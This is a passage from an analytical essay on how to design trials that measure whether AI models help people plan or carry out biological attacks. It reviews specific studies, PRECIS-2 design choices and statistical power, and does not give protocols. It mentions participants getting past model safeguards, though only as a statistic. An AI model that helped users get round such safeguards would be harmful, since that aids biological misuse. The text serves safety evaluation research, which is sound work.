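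Experts benefit first because they know what to ask and can recognize a wrong answer. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model performed better for users with more scientific expertise. Testers of Mythos 5.1 similarly noticed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. OpenAI's 2024 figures are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because the experts had a less restricted model.

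The usual reply is that experts have less to gain from AI. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently told Anthropic that it helped most where the user knew least, though one of them cautioned that people may simply not notice a model's mistakes outside their own field. Both sides could be right, because the person who gains most from AI may not be the first to become dangerous. In the invented example below, a plan is workable if it scores at least 80.

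| User | Score without AI | Score with AI | Uplift | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10 | 40 | 30 | Still fails |
| Biologist with some relevant training | 60 | 85 | 25 | Now succeeds |
| Weapons specialist | 90 | 95 | 5 | Could already succeed |

On this argument, novices gain the most from AI but still fail, while specialists succeed with or without it, though it might save them time. The concern is people in between, who lack a few pieces of knowledge that the model can supply. This is a good reason to recruit people with partial expertise, and a much weaker reason to recruit leading specialists. Anthropic found that specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, whereas none of the ten PhD-level biologists to whom it gave Mythos Preview produced a plan that graders judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

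**Some experts might attack.** Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax attacks make this premise credible. The main reply is that novices vastly outnumber experts. The extra risk from AI in each population is roughly

number of people × share who would attempt an attack × rise in their chance of success

On the figures given earlier, the American public outnumbers holders of biology doctorates by 1,500 to 1. If the same share of each group would attempt an attack, raising the public's chance of success by 0.01 percentage points adds as much risk as raising the biologists' chance by 15 points.

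This is a strong reason to care about novices, but it makes a negative result from a novice trial less reassuring. One more success in Active Site's AI group would have raised the group's success rate by 1.3 percentage points, more than 100 times the rise in this example. A trial of that size cannot detect such a small effect, even though the effect could matter across a whole population. A trial with experts would be more likely to detect the 15-point rise, but it would still need far more than a dozen people.

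There is little evidence about whether the delay between expert and novice success is long enough to matter. To measure it, researchers would have to give both groups the same task and the same series of models, and record when each group began to succeed. OpenAI gave students and experts the same tasks, but only once and with different versions of GPT-4. Even a short delay could matter if a trial takes many months to run and publish.

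At least one developer has applied safeguards without waiting for novices to succeed. Anthropic says it is difficult to tell with full confidence whether Mythos 5 passes the CB-1 threshold, which concerns people with basic technical training. It treats the model as if it does and applies the corresponding safeguards, partly because the model can save even specialists substantial time. Regulators and other developers may not do the same. But the example shows that the late-warning argument, which assumes that decision-makers wait for novices to succeed, is a reason to act sooner rather than a reason to avoid novice trials.

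The argument for expert trials is persuasive for a developer that wants an early warning, provided the developer recruits experts whose remaining difficulties a model could plausibly solve. Novice trials are still necessary to find out whether a much larger population has gained a dangerous ability, because participants in expert trials already have skills that novices would need to learn.

### Pay, motivation and persistence

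Attackers have personal reasons to keep going, whereas most study participants need to be paid. A large bonus for success resembles an attacker's situation more than hourly pay does, but it may have little effect on a very hard task. If about 6 per cent of people succeed, a participant who knows the odds would expect a $2,000 bonus to be worth only $120 on average. Smaller rewards for each completed stage would keep more people interested, although some might concentrate on the easy stages.

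Researchers can also select for persistence. Screening out unreliable patients makes a medical trial more explanatory, but similar screening in an uplift study can make the participants more realistic. If the threat model describes someone who would work through a year of failures, researchers could ask applicants to spend a week on a frustrating task and accept only those who finish it. If it describes an impulsive attacker, this screening would make the sample less realistic. Researchers should do any screening before assigning applicants to groups, because access to AI could affect who gives up.

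How a study recruits participants also affects the uplift it measures. An advertisement that promises access to advanced AI will attract enthusiasts, and those assigned to the comparison group may be disappointed and make less effort, which would inflate the measured uplift. Researchers can reduce the problem by advertising the task instead of the technology, or by offering the comparison group access to the model after the study.

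Hiring through an agency is quicker, but it also affects who takes part. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists an earlier Anthropic trial with groups of 8 to 10 people, who had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic found them through Sepal AI and Mercor, companies that supply contract workers for AI projects. People who sign up for such work are probably more comfortable with AI than most novices, and they may have learned what graders like to see in a written answer. They could be good stand-ins for attackers who already use AI regularly, but their results would probably overstate how much the model currently helps a lone novice with ordinary experience of chatbots.

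## How freely AI is used and how much support is given

Because an uplift study measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, a weak model used well can produce the same result as a strong model used badly. Researchers use the word elicitation for getting an AI system to show the full ability it has, through skill, tools or preparation. A simplified formula shows how ability and skill combine:

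score with AI = score without AI + share drawn out × (best possible score with AI − score without AI)

The best possible score is what an ideal user would achieve with the model. The share drawn out is the fraction of the potential gain that a real participant achieves.

Suppose participants score 20 out of 100 without AI and 40 with it, so a trial reports an uplift of 20 points. If the best possible score with the model is 60, they achieved half the potential gain, and if it is 100, they achieved a quarter. Practice could add at most 20 more points in the first case and 60 in the second, so a developer would want to know which case applies.

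When participants get more support, the result depends more on the model and less on their own skill. Three PRECIS-2 design choices affect this balance: organisation, flexibility of delivery and flexibility of adherence.

### Novices with AI on eight biology benchmarks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested biology novices with and without AI on eight benchmarks. All the tasks were written or computer-based. The AI group could use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including a Google tool that writes research reports. The comparison group had ordinary web search. Most of the multiple-choice questions had a 90-minute limit, and the longest task, a design exercise called Long-Form Virology, allowed 13 hours.

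One cohort of ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, answered the shorter questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other cohort, 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, did the longer tasks. The researchers randomly assigned each of these 47 people to work with or without AI.

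Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, so it compares the odds of a correct answer rather than the percentage of correct answers. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent without AI and just over 17 per cent with it, or about three and a half times as high.

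The AI group did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work, it scored 28 per cent and the comparison group scored 5 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the scores were 41 and 10 per cent. Novices with AI beat experts without AI on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. This comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

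The exception was Long-Form Virology, on which the AI group scored 53 per cent and the comparison group 58 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers think the uplift was probably reduced because they had given both groups the published paper behind the task, so nobody had to search for it. Giving both groups the same support keeps a comparison fair, but it can also remove a difficulty that AI would have helped with.

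### What the small cohorts limit

The ten people in the first cohort made roughly 390 attempts at about 200 questions. Each of them worked under both conditions, so differences in general ability largely cancel out, but differences in how much each person gains from AI remain. If those gains have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their average gain has a standard error of about 3 points (10 ÷ √10), however many questions the ten people answer. The study provides good evidence that AI helped these people, but its estimate of how much AI would help novices in general is much less certain.

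The participants were also unusual for novices, because some had experience testing language models and writing prompts, and most of those who answered the written questions were staff paid by the hour. They may have gotten more out of the models than a lone novice with ordinary experience of chatbots would. The order of conditions for the first cohort alternated in a fixed pattern, which protects against bias less well than random assignment.

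The second cohort was larger, but the researchers split it across four long tasks, with about 15 people on each, or seven or eight per condition. On one programming task, the AI group averaged 78 per cent and the comparison group 17 per cent. On another, everyone in both groups scored zero. With so few people, the result for any one task could easily change if the researchers repeated it.

### Why novices scored below the models

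When Zhang and colleagues gave the questions directly to the models, the models often did better than the novices who were using them.

| Benchmark | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model), 11% (average) |

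A participant who pasted each written question into a model and submitted its answer would, on average, match the model's own score. That score is therefore roughly the least an ideal user could achieve. Novices who score lower must be choosing weaker models, asking in ways that produce worse answers, or rejecting correct answers.

The participants' notes suggest that all three are possible. About 80 per cent of the AI group asked a model for a direct answer at least once, 83 per cent tried to check what a model had told them, and 52 per cent were unsure which model to believe. A novice who cannot judge the biology may replace a correct answer with a wrong one after checking it. Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but this is a correlation, and people may defer more on questions that are easy for the models.

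Part of the gap comes from comparing the novices with the best model, which the researchers identified after seeing the scores. The novices had to choose a model without that information. The average model is a fairer comparison, and the novices matched it on the pathogen test.

The cases in which novices did better are also doubtful. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. On Long-Form Virology, novices with AI beat the models' average, but that average counted each refusal as zero, and two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts. The instructions for participants also left out a required part of the task, so the researchers marked people and models against slightly different criteria.

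Even with these reservations, the gaps on the first two benchmarks are large. On the molecular biology test, novices with AI scored only about half as high as the best model. A trial of ordinary users can therefore greatly understate what they could do with better habits of using AI, at least on written questions. The gap is much harder to interpret for laboratory work, because a model's written answers do not measure what a person can do by hand.

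### The choices that change the balance

The table below sets out six choices that affect how much participants draw out of an AI system.

| Choice | PRECIS-2 domain | More explanatory | More pragmatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of models | Flexibility (delivery) | One model that the researchers select | Any model the target user could get |
| Updates | Flexibility (delivery) | One frozen version | Updates as developers release them |
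| Safeguards | Flexibility (delivery) | Off | Whatever the target user would face |
| Training | Organisation | Expert coaching in AI use | Only what the target user would have |
| Prompts, tools and expert help | Organisation | Supplied by the researchers | Only what the target user could find, build or hire |
| Use of AI | Flexibility (adherence) | Required and monitored | Left to the participant |

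A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what that model adds, which favours a study with one fixed version. Real users, however, can switch between models. Having several raises the best possible score, because they have different strengths, but it is also harder for the user. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants noticed that Claude and Gemini gave contradictory answers and did outside research to resolve it, whereas another person might have believed the more confidently worded answer.

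### Models that change during a study

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, because developers also alter the hidden instructions, filters and tools around it. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that an updated model refused more requests. The researcher had also lost access to the earlier version, and said that an unnoticed update during a three-month study would mean "comparing apples and oranges".

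If the AI system is updated during a study and everyone in the AI group receives the update on the same day, the comparison with the other group remains fair, but the result describes access to a changing system. For example, if the uplift is 4 points with the old version and 12 with the new one, and the switch comes halfway through, the study might report 8 points, which is not the uplift of either version. If the developer releases the update gradually, some participants may have the new version while others still have the old one, and the AI group is then no longer receiving a single treatment.

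Zhang and colleagues added Claude Opus 4 to the available models after it came out halfway through their data collection. They found that this had no significant effect on the results, but only 11 per cent of participants used the model, so the study could have missed a small or moderate effect.

Developers could prevent unnoticed changes by guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of a study, labelling every version clearly, or giving researchers access to old versions in a secure environment. Paskov and colleagues list these three options, all of which depend on the developer's cooperation. Freezing a model also has a drawback, because users soon move on to newer ones. Developers launched four leading models during Active Site's laboratory trial, by Righetti's count in his METR post.

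Righetti proposes running detailed trials about twice a year. If decision-makers need constant evidence, he suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. He says adding another model to a trial is straightforward, since most costs are fixed. This is true if participants just have one more model to choose from. To measure the new model's own uplift, researchers would need to assign it to a separate group large enough to give a useful answer.

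Allowing updates is the pragmatic choice for a threat model that covers many months. The researchers should record which version each participant used and report the uplift as the effect of access over that period. They should also rescore the design after a major update. Norton, Loudon and colleagues (2021), in *Designing provider-focused implementation trials with purpose and intent*, note that PRECIS-2 scores can change during a trial, whether or not the researchers planned it.

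### Safeguards on or off

Switching off safeguards is idealized for a commercial model whose public version has strong protections, because ordinary users will never have the unprotected version. It may be realistic for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, because the developer no longer controls its filters. But running such a model can take more equipment and technical skill than using a commercial chatbot. A study that gives a lone novice an open-weight model already set up on a powerful computer could therefore be pragmatic about safeguards but explanatory about organisation.

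The right setting also depends on the decision. A developer that wants to know how much protection a model needs should test it with safeguards off. To estimate the risk that remains after release, it should test the protected version. If the uplift is 20 points without safeguards and 5 points with them, the safeguards prevented 15 points of uplift among the participants. Attackers might persist longer after a refusal than participants paid by the hour, so the remaining 5 points could be an underestimate. If the developer discovers a weakness in its safeguards after release, the 20-point figure would become the relevant one.

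If only one of these tests is possible, the test without safeguards is the better choice for most release decisions because it measures an ability that remains if the safeguards fail. But the result should not be presented as the uplift available to the public, and it does not measure how well the safeguards work.

Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on. They report that 89.6 per cent of participants in the AI group showed no sign of difficulty in overcoming them, and conclude that current safeguards hardly hinder misuse. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because an AI system coded the participants' notes for signs of difficulty, and anyone who did not mention a problem was counted as having none. The percentages for the AI group are also consistent with a total of 77 cases, but only 57 people took part in the whole study, so the researchers probably counted some people more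 than once.

The models' refusals on Long-Form Virology show that safeguards did block some requests. The refusals also lowered the models' scores for a reason unrelated to biological knowledge. Researchers who want to measure ability should report refusals separately from wrong answers, because both score zero, but a model that refuses could become more dangerous without further training, while one that doesn't know the answer could not.

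### Training, prepared tools and expert help

People who know how to prompt a model get more out of it, and Paskov and colleagues list several ways to handle differences in this skill. Researchers can test applicants and select the more proficient, give everyone introductory training, or account for skill when they randomize participants or analyse the results. Selection and training change the kind of user the study describes, whereas accounting for skill mainly makes the estimate more precise.

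The interviewees' view that practice with AI matters is plausible, but the trials have not yet measured the effect of practice well. In Active Site's trial, which gave everyone a short introduction to AI, Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that earlier experience with AI changed AI's effect on success at cell culture (P = 0.12). The test was exploratory and covered only one task, so it could have missed an important difference. A few hours of instruction also cannot reproduce what people learn from months of regular use.

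Whether training counts as extra support depends on what the target user would get anyway. *A dynamic application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate implementation*, which concerns a trial in nursing homes, uses as its standard how a nursing home company would normally introduce a new programme. In a highly pragmatic trial, the company would supply most of the staff, training materials and equipment. By the same reasoning, a pragmatic uplift study can include tutorials a developer publishes with its model.

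Prepared prompts and software support participants more than training does, because they do some of the participants' work. They can make a study a better test of the model, since the result depends less on whether a novice thinks of the right question. At the extreme, the participant only follows the model's instructions in the laboratory.

Support can contain the answer. If a biologist writes prompts that name the right method, the AI group receives the biologist's knowledge as well as the model's, and the measured uplift would be too large. AI specialists with no special knowledge of the task should therefore prepare the prompts, and an outside biologist should check them for hints. The same rule should apply to experts who help participants during the study. They can explain how to attach a file or ask a model to check its work, but should not say whether an answer is correct.

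Norton and colleagues adapted PRECIS-2 for trials that try to change how health professionals work, for example through coaching. Their version scores the resources and flexibility of the coaching separately from the flexibility of the treatment those professionals give patients. Uplift researchers could likewise score AI training separately from AI use. A study might give participants a strict course in AI use and then let them use the model however they like, and a single flexibility score would not show this difference.

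### Required, encouraged or optional use

Requiring participants to use AI is the explanatory choice, because it stops people who ignore the model from diluting its measured effect. If 60 per cent of the AI group choose to use the model and gain 10 points each, while the rest gain nothing, the average effect of giving a group like this one access is 6 points. How to analyse the results of people who do not use the AI is a separate statistical question.

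Requiring participants to use AI does not always produce a larger uplift than letting them choose when to use it. Skilled users know when to stop and watch a video, read a manual or ask a person instead. Requiring participants to consult the model at every step could waste their time or lead them to follow bad advice.

Zhang and colleagues took a middle course by encouraging the AI group to use the models. Participants also had to submit their best answer and a confidence rating every half hour, which may have kept them working more steadily than they would have on their own. If the trial is meant to reflect a novice working alone, a score of about 3 for flexibility of adherence seems fair.

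A study can let participants decide how much to use a tool and still be explanatory in other ways. *Assessing the Pragmatic Nature of Mobile Health Interventions Promoting Physical Activity* reviews 22 programmes that used phones or similar devices to encourage exercise. They averaged 3.73 for flexibility of adherence, mostly because people could use the apps when they liked. The averages for organisation and flexibility of delivery were only 2.36 and 2.41, partly because some programmes required in-person meetings or clinician supervision. An uplift study could easily do the same by making AI use optional but carefully setting up the system and explaining it to participants.

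### Randomizing support as well as access

Researchers could study both supported and unsupported users in one trial with four groups. They would randomly assign each participant to have AI or not and, separately, to get support or not. For participants with AI, the support might be a day of training, prepared prompts and an AI specialist on call. Supported participants without AI would get the same amount of help from a research librarian.

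The success rates below are invented.

| | No support | Support | Gain from support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Internet and AI | 16% | 34% | 18 points |
| Uplift from AI | 6 points | 20 points | |

A trial without support would have reported an uplift of 6 points, and a trial with support would have reported 20. The four-cell design reveals both, along with the difference between them:

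(34 − 14) − (16 − 10) = 14 points

This 14-point difference is how much more AI adds when people have support. In this example, unsupported novices leave much of the model's ability unused. If the uplift had been 6 points in both columns, better support would have made no difference, and the limit would more likely lie in the model or the task. Researchers should report the two uplifts separately, because the 13-point average does not describe the uplift for either kind of user.

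The cells also need separate PRECIS-2 scores, as Loudon and colleagues advise for groups that differ greatly. For decisions about a lone novice, the unsupported cells would be more pragmatic than the supported ones. For decisions about a funded group with its own AI specialists, support would be the realistic condition. The same trial could therefore inform decisions about both kinds of actor, provided the participants were otherwise suitable stand-ins.

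The main drawback is the number of participants needed. With the rates in the table and the usual 80 per cent chance of detection, detecting the 20-point uplift among supported participants would take about 70 people per cell. Detecting the 6-point uplift without support would take nearly 490 in each of its two cells. Detecting the 14-point difference between the two uplifts would take about 230 per cell, or more than 900 people altogether. Active Site's laboratory trial was expensive with only about a sixth of that total, so a full four-cell version is unlikely to be affordable.

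Written tasks are more promising, because participants can do several of them and earn partial credit, which gives more information per person. Researchers could also start everyone without support and then randomly choose half of each group to receive it midway. Each person's early results would help account for differences in ability, so the study would need fewer people. Starting with support and then removing it would not work, because participants cannot unlearn their training.

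A study that gives participants training, prompts and expert help together cannot show which of them mattered. That is acceptable if the aim is to find out whether poor elicitation is holding participants back, and a later study could test the parts separately. Performance with this support also doesn't establish the most that the model could do, because users may later discover techniques that today's specialists don't know.

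Researchers can detect some of this unused ability in written tasks by also testing the model alone. If novices score lower than the model even with support, they are not using everything it can do. There is no equally simple check for laboratory tasks, because a person still has to carry out the work.

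## Setting, length of study and choice of outcome

People can answer written questions at any desk in an afternoon, but laboratory work needs equipment and days of waiting while cells grow, and much of the skill is hard to put into words. Researchers therefore have to decide where participants will work, how long they will have, how closely to watch them and what will count as success. PRECIS-2 covers most of these choices in its domains for setting, follow-up and primary outcome, but it has no domain for the length of a study.

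### The workplace

The setting affects how hard the task is and how good an AI system's advice is. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) describe preparing for a small study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Volunteers tried a version of ChatGPT that could take in video and speech, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to a text-based model. But a model may still give better advice about common machines than unusual ones, so researchers should use equipment that the target user could plausibly have.

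Under some threat models, the target user never enters a laboratory. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), an essay on two recent uplift studies, describes a novice who designs an experiment with AI and leaves the practical work to trained staff or an automated laboratory. The pragmatic setting for a study of such novices is a desk with a computer, though researchers would still need a laboratory to test whether the designs work.

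### How closely to watch participants

In PRECIS-2, follow-up means how closely researchers observe participants, not how long participants have to work. A year-long study that collects only computer logs therefore has less intensive follow-up than a one-day study with an observer at every bench.

Close observation can change how people behave. The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues required participants to submit a best guess at regular intervals, which gives them a reason to keep working. An observer at the bench may make a novice more careful, or too embarrassed to try something. In misuse research, people who know that someone will read their chatbot conversations may avoid questions that would look bad.

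If observation affects both groups equally, the comparison between them stays fair, although the measured uplift may differ from the uplift people would get unobserved. Observation that affects only one group is a more serious problem. For example, a daily questionnaire that asks whether AI was useful could remind the AI group to use it. Researchers could test for this by giving the questionnaire to a random half of each group.

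Laboratory studies of novices need some observation. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend watching novices at all times in a laboratory, partly for safety and partly because their own observations proved surprisingly informative. They advise using several observers who take notes independently and follow clear rules about when to intervene. Such a study can therefore hardly score a 5 for follow-up.

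### How long to give them

The length of a study can change the uplift even if AI helps equally throughout. Suppose a novice without AI has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in any given week, and AI doubles this to 10 per cent. The share of people who have succeeded after t weeks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵗ

where p is the weekly chance.

| Length of study | Succeeded without AI | Succeeded with AI | Uplift |
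|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5% | 10% | 5 points |
| 8 weeks | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| 26 weeks | 74% | 94% | 20 points |
| 52 weeks | 93% | 99.6% | 7 points |

A study would find little uplift after one week, when hardly anyone has finished, or after one year, when nearly everyone has. The example assumes that nobody gives up or learns from failure. If people without AI can never get past a certain step, their success rate stays flat and the uplift keeps growing. Researchers should therefore report results at several dates and base their main conclusion on the result closest to the time the threat model allows.

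Some evidence suggests that the length of a study affects the uplift measured. In the computer-based study, the AI group's scores rose over time on most benchmarks, while the comparison group's hardly changed. Stopping the study early would have made the uplift look smaller.

A determined attacker would also try again after failing. Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest choosing the size of the AI group to account for this. For an attacker with a 1 per cent chance of giving up after each failure, they would want at least 100 people in the group. Such an attacker would make about 100 attempts on average if every attempt failed, so the rule seems to use 100 participants to represent one persistent person. They are a poor substitute, because a persistent person learns from each failure, while 100 beginners may all make the same early mistakes. Giving each participant more time would account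 for persistence more directly.

### Four kinds of outcome

Uplift studies cannot measure attacks, so researchers have to choose an outcome that comes before one. The table lists the main options, starting with the one furthest from an attack.

| Outcome | What success shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The person can find or recognize a correct answer | Whether the person would think of the question, or could use the answer |
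| A written plan that experts grade | The person can put together a plan that looks workable | Whether the plan would work, and whether the person could carry it out |
| Separate laboratory steps | The person can do each step in a laboratory that someone else has equipped | Whether the person could link the steps |
| A whole workflow on harmless stand-ins | The person can take a practical job from start to finish | Whether the person could obtain dangerous materials and use the product to do harm |

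On the adapted scale, a trial scores 1 for primary outcome if it tests participants with knowledge questions and 5 if it tests them on a whole workflow. The Active Site trial falls between the last two rows because participants had to complete several practical tasks but did not use the product of one task in the next.

The order reflects how much of the work participants do, not how much of an attack the study covers. A written plan can include obtaining materials, avoiding the police and reaching a target because nobody carries it out, while a laboratory study has to leave these steps out. A plan can therefore cover more parts of an attack, but it is weaker evidence about each one.

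### When a surrogate misleads

Medical trials often use surrogate endpoints, such as the heart measurement in the Nottingham dialysis trial, because they are usually quicker or cheaper to obtain than the outcomes that matter to patients. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, and in the 1980s doctors commonly prescribed drugs to suppress them. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, the drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but the patients who took them were more likely to die.

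The surrogate failed even though irregular heartbeats do predict death. A surrogate is good only if a treatment's effect on it carries over to the outcome, which is a stricter condition than predicting the outcome. Similarly, people who do well on a virology test may also do well in a laboratory, but raising their test scores with AI won't necessarily improve their laboratory work.

A written test overstates uplift if AI answers questions that were never the real obstacle, and understates it if AI helps mainly with things outside the test, such as working out why an experiment failed or encouraging a beginner to continue.

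The size of the uplift can also change a great deal between one outcome and another. Suppose a novice needs both a sound plan and the skill to carry it out, and the two are independent, so that

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out

If AI raises the chance of producing a sound plan from 20 to 80 per cent, but only 2 per cent of people can carry one out, the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.4 to 1.6 per cent. A study of planning would report an uplift of 60 percentage points, and a study of the whole task would report 1.2. In both studies, AI would make success four times as likely. That ratio would be smaller for the whole task if AI mostly improved the plans of people who lacked the practical skill to carry them out.

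Medical researchers can check a surrogate against the real outcome by looking across many trials that measured both. There are far too few laboratory uplift trials to do this. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or more large laboratory studies to identify exactly where AI helps, then building cheaper tests around those points for use on later models. These tests would be surrogates with some evidence behind them, but researchers would still have to check them periodically against new laboratory studies, because a later model might help at different points.

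### RAND's graded attack plans

In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, published an early study of graded plans, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Twelve teams of three played malicious groups planning an attack, with three teams assigned to each of four scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two also had a language model from summer 2023, either "LLM A" or "LLM B". Each person could spend up to 80 hours on the plan over seven weeks.

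Four experts in biology and four in security graded the plans from 1 (entirely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The main outcome, viability, combined the two kinds of grade in a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This penalizes plans that are strong in only one area. In one scenario, the team with LLM A scored higher than the internet-only team for operations (4.50 compared with 3.00) but lower for biology (1.25 compared with 4.25). Its plan was therefore much less viable, scoring 2.37 compared with 3.57.

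On average, plans scored 3.30 with a language model and 3.52 without one. Chance could easily explain the 0.22-point difference (P = 0.64). The published statistics imply a 95 per cent interval from roughly −1.2 to +0.8, so the study could have missed an improvement of about 0.8 points. Mouton and colleagues estimate that they could have detected a difference of about 1 point, and that detecting one of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. The number of teams needed rises with the inverse square of the difference to be detected, so the true figure is probably closer to twenty times.

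The researchers concluded that the models could not help plan a biological attack. The scores alone do not support such a firm conclusion. The researchers also relied on the chat records, where they found nothing that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage, and they acknowledged that their results could not rule out risk. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that the findings should shape future research but should not be treated as conclusive.

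Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to AI. The researchers added three teams with unusual backgrounds to one of the scenarios, and two of them used LLM B. One of these two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and it scored 1.25. The other was highly experienced with language models and scored 5.24, the best result in the study. The original LLM B team for that scenario scored 3.24. The researchers attribute the best score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. That score may also be too high, because only four experts graded the plan, and they did not hold the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

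None of the plans reached the satisfactory range. But a grade is an expert's opinion of a document, and nobody can check it by carrying out the attack. AI can also change how a document reads. In the computer-based study, AI users' answers were about 38 words longer on average and more often contained step-by-step lists. Such differences may let blinded graders guess which group wrote a plan, or lead them to mistake fluent detail for sound judgment.

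### Ten novices in a Los Alamos laboratory

In the main part of their pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues tested practical skill by asking ten employees of the Los Alamos laboratory to get common laboratory bacteria to produce proinsulin, the substance from which the body makes insulin. None of the ten had done this kind of work before. The researchers randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet and five to use the internet alone. The task took about three days. Everyone could make two attempts, and an expert offered help to people who got stuck.

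| Result | AI group | Comparison group | Chance of at least this large a lead if AI had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 26% |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 50% |
| Final test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 50% |

The AI group was ahead on all three measures, but the last column, calculated here from the published counts, shows that this is weak evidence with only ten people. Only a lead of four or more people would have been statistically significant. The expert help also makes the result harder to interpret, because it may have helped participants whom AI would otherwise have helped.

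The pilot also contains a small example of a misleading surrogate outcome. Seven people passed the daily checks, which mostly tested whether the bacteria had grown, but the final test found proinsulin in only five of the samples. A study that relied only on the daily checks would have overstated success in both groups.

The researchers recommend tasks that very few people in the comparison group can complete. Their own task was too easy by this standard, partly because of the expert help. They suggest making tasks harder by limiting time or by supplying incomplete or mislabelled materials. A harder task may also be too hard for the AI group, as happened with the core tasks in the Active Site trial, so a pilot should include people with and without AI. Mislabelled materials would also make the study less realistic, unless the threat model involves an unreliable supplier.

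More controversially, they argue that uplift studies should concentrate on describing how AI changes people's work and give up formal tests of whether uplift occurred, because regulators and designers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Description is the best use of a study with ten participants, but it is not enough for a developer that sets a numerical threshold in advance, as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.5.

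### Why the computer-based and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found that AI more than tripled novices' accuracy on written and computer-based tasks. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues found no clear effect. Their best estimate was that AI made the success rate on a typical laboratory task 1.42 times as high. Both studies recruited novices and used AI models from mid-2025.

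Chance probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the computer-based and laboratory results. If accuracy without AI was 5 per cent, the interval for the computer-based result implies that accuracy with AI was 2.4 to 5.3 times as high. The interval for the laboratory estimate is 0.74 to 2.62, so the two barely overlap, but the studies differed in many ways.

| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
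|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions, design and programming | Practical biology |
| Outcome | Correct answers or working designs | Samples that passed a laboratory test |
| Starting point | A precise question or assignment | A goal, with no instructions |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest task | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Participants | 57, some with experience of testing AI models | 153, mostly undergraduates |
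| Models | Several from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Largely the same, with newer ones added later |
| Safeguards | On | Safety classifiers off |

Differences in models and safeguards are poor explanations for the smaller uplift in the laboratory. Participants there had models that were at least as good and less restricted, which should have produced a larger uplift. The extra time could have allowed the comparison group to catch up at cell culture, where more than half of that group succeeded, but it does not explain the results for cloning and virus production, where most people in both groups failed.

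Scoring probably accounts for some of the difference. On three of the computer-based benchmarks, each question listed several statements, and participants had to identify all the correct ones. If a question has five statements and a person judges each independently, someone who is right about 55 per cent of statements will get the whole question right 5 per cent of the time (0.55⁵), and someone who is right about 70 per cent will do so 17 per cent of the time (0.70⁵). These question-level figures are close to the overall accuracies in the study, so a moderate gain in knowledge could look like a threefold gain in performance. But scoring cannot be the only reason, because the AI group also did better on these benchmarks when the researchers gave partial credit.

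Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask a model or how to recognize a wrong answer. The novices in the computer-based study gained a great deal, but they started with a precise, technical question that they could paste into a model. Novices in a laboratory first have to notice that something has gone wrong and then describe it. This could explain much of the difference between the two studies' results, though neither study tested it.

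*From Protocol to Pipette* concludes that AI is breaking down the mental obstacles to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. The laboratory results fit this only in part. Cell culture depends heavily on physical technique, yet AI came closest to a clear benefit on that task. Cloning requires more design work, but the AI group did slightly worse at it than the comparison group.

The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate a single cause. A better test would measure several outcomes in one trial. For example, participants could write a plan for a harmless laboratory task and then carry it out, while a trained technician follows a copy of the same plan. If the technician succeeded more often with the AI group's plans but the AI users did no better than the comparison group, the remaining obstacle would be practical skill. If the technician did no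 better with the AI group's plans, the models would not be helping novices to plan, even if they answered written questions well.

### Whole tasks and partial steps

Completing a whole workflow is the most relevant outcome, but few novices manage it, and rare successes make uplift hard to detect. If AI doubles the odds of success and 6 per cent of people succeed without it, a study needs about 450 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. To detect the same doubling on an easier step that 50 per cent complete without AI, it needs about 140 in each group.

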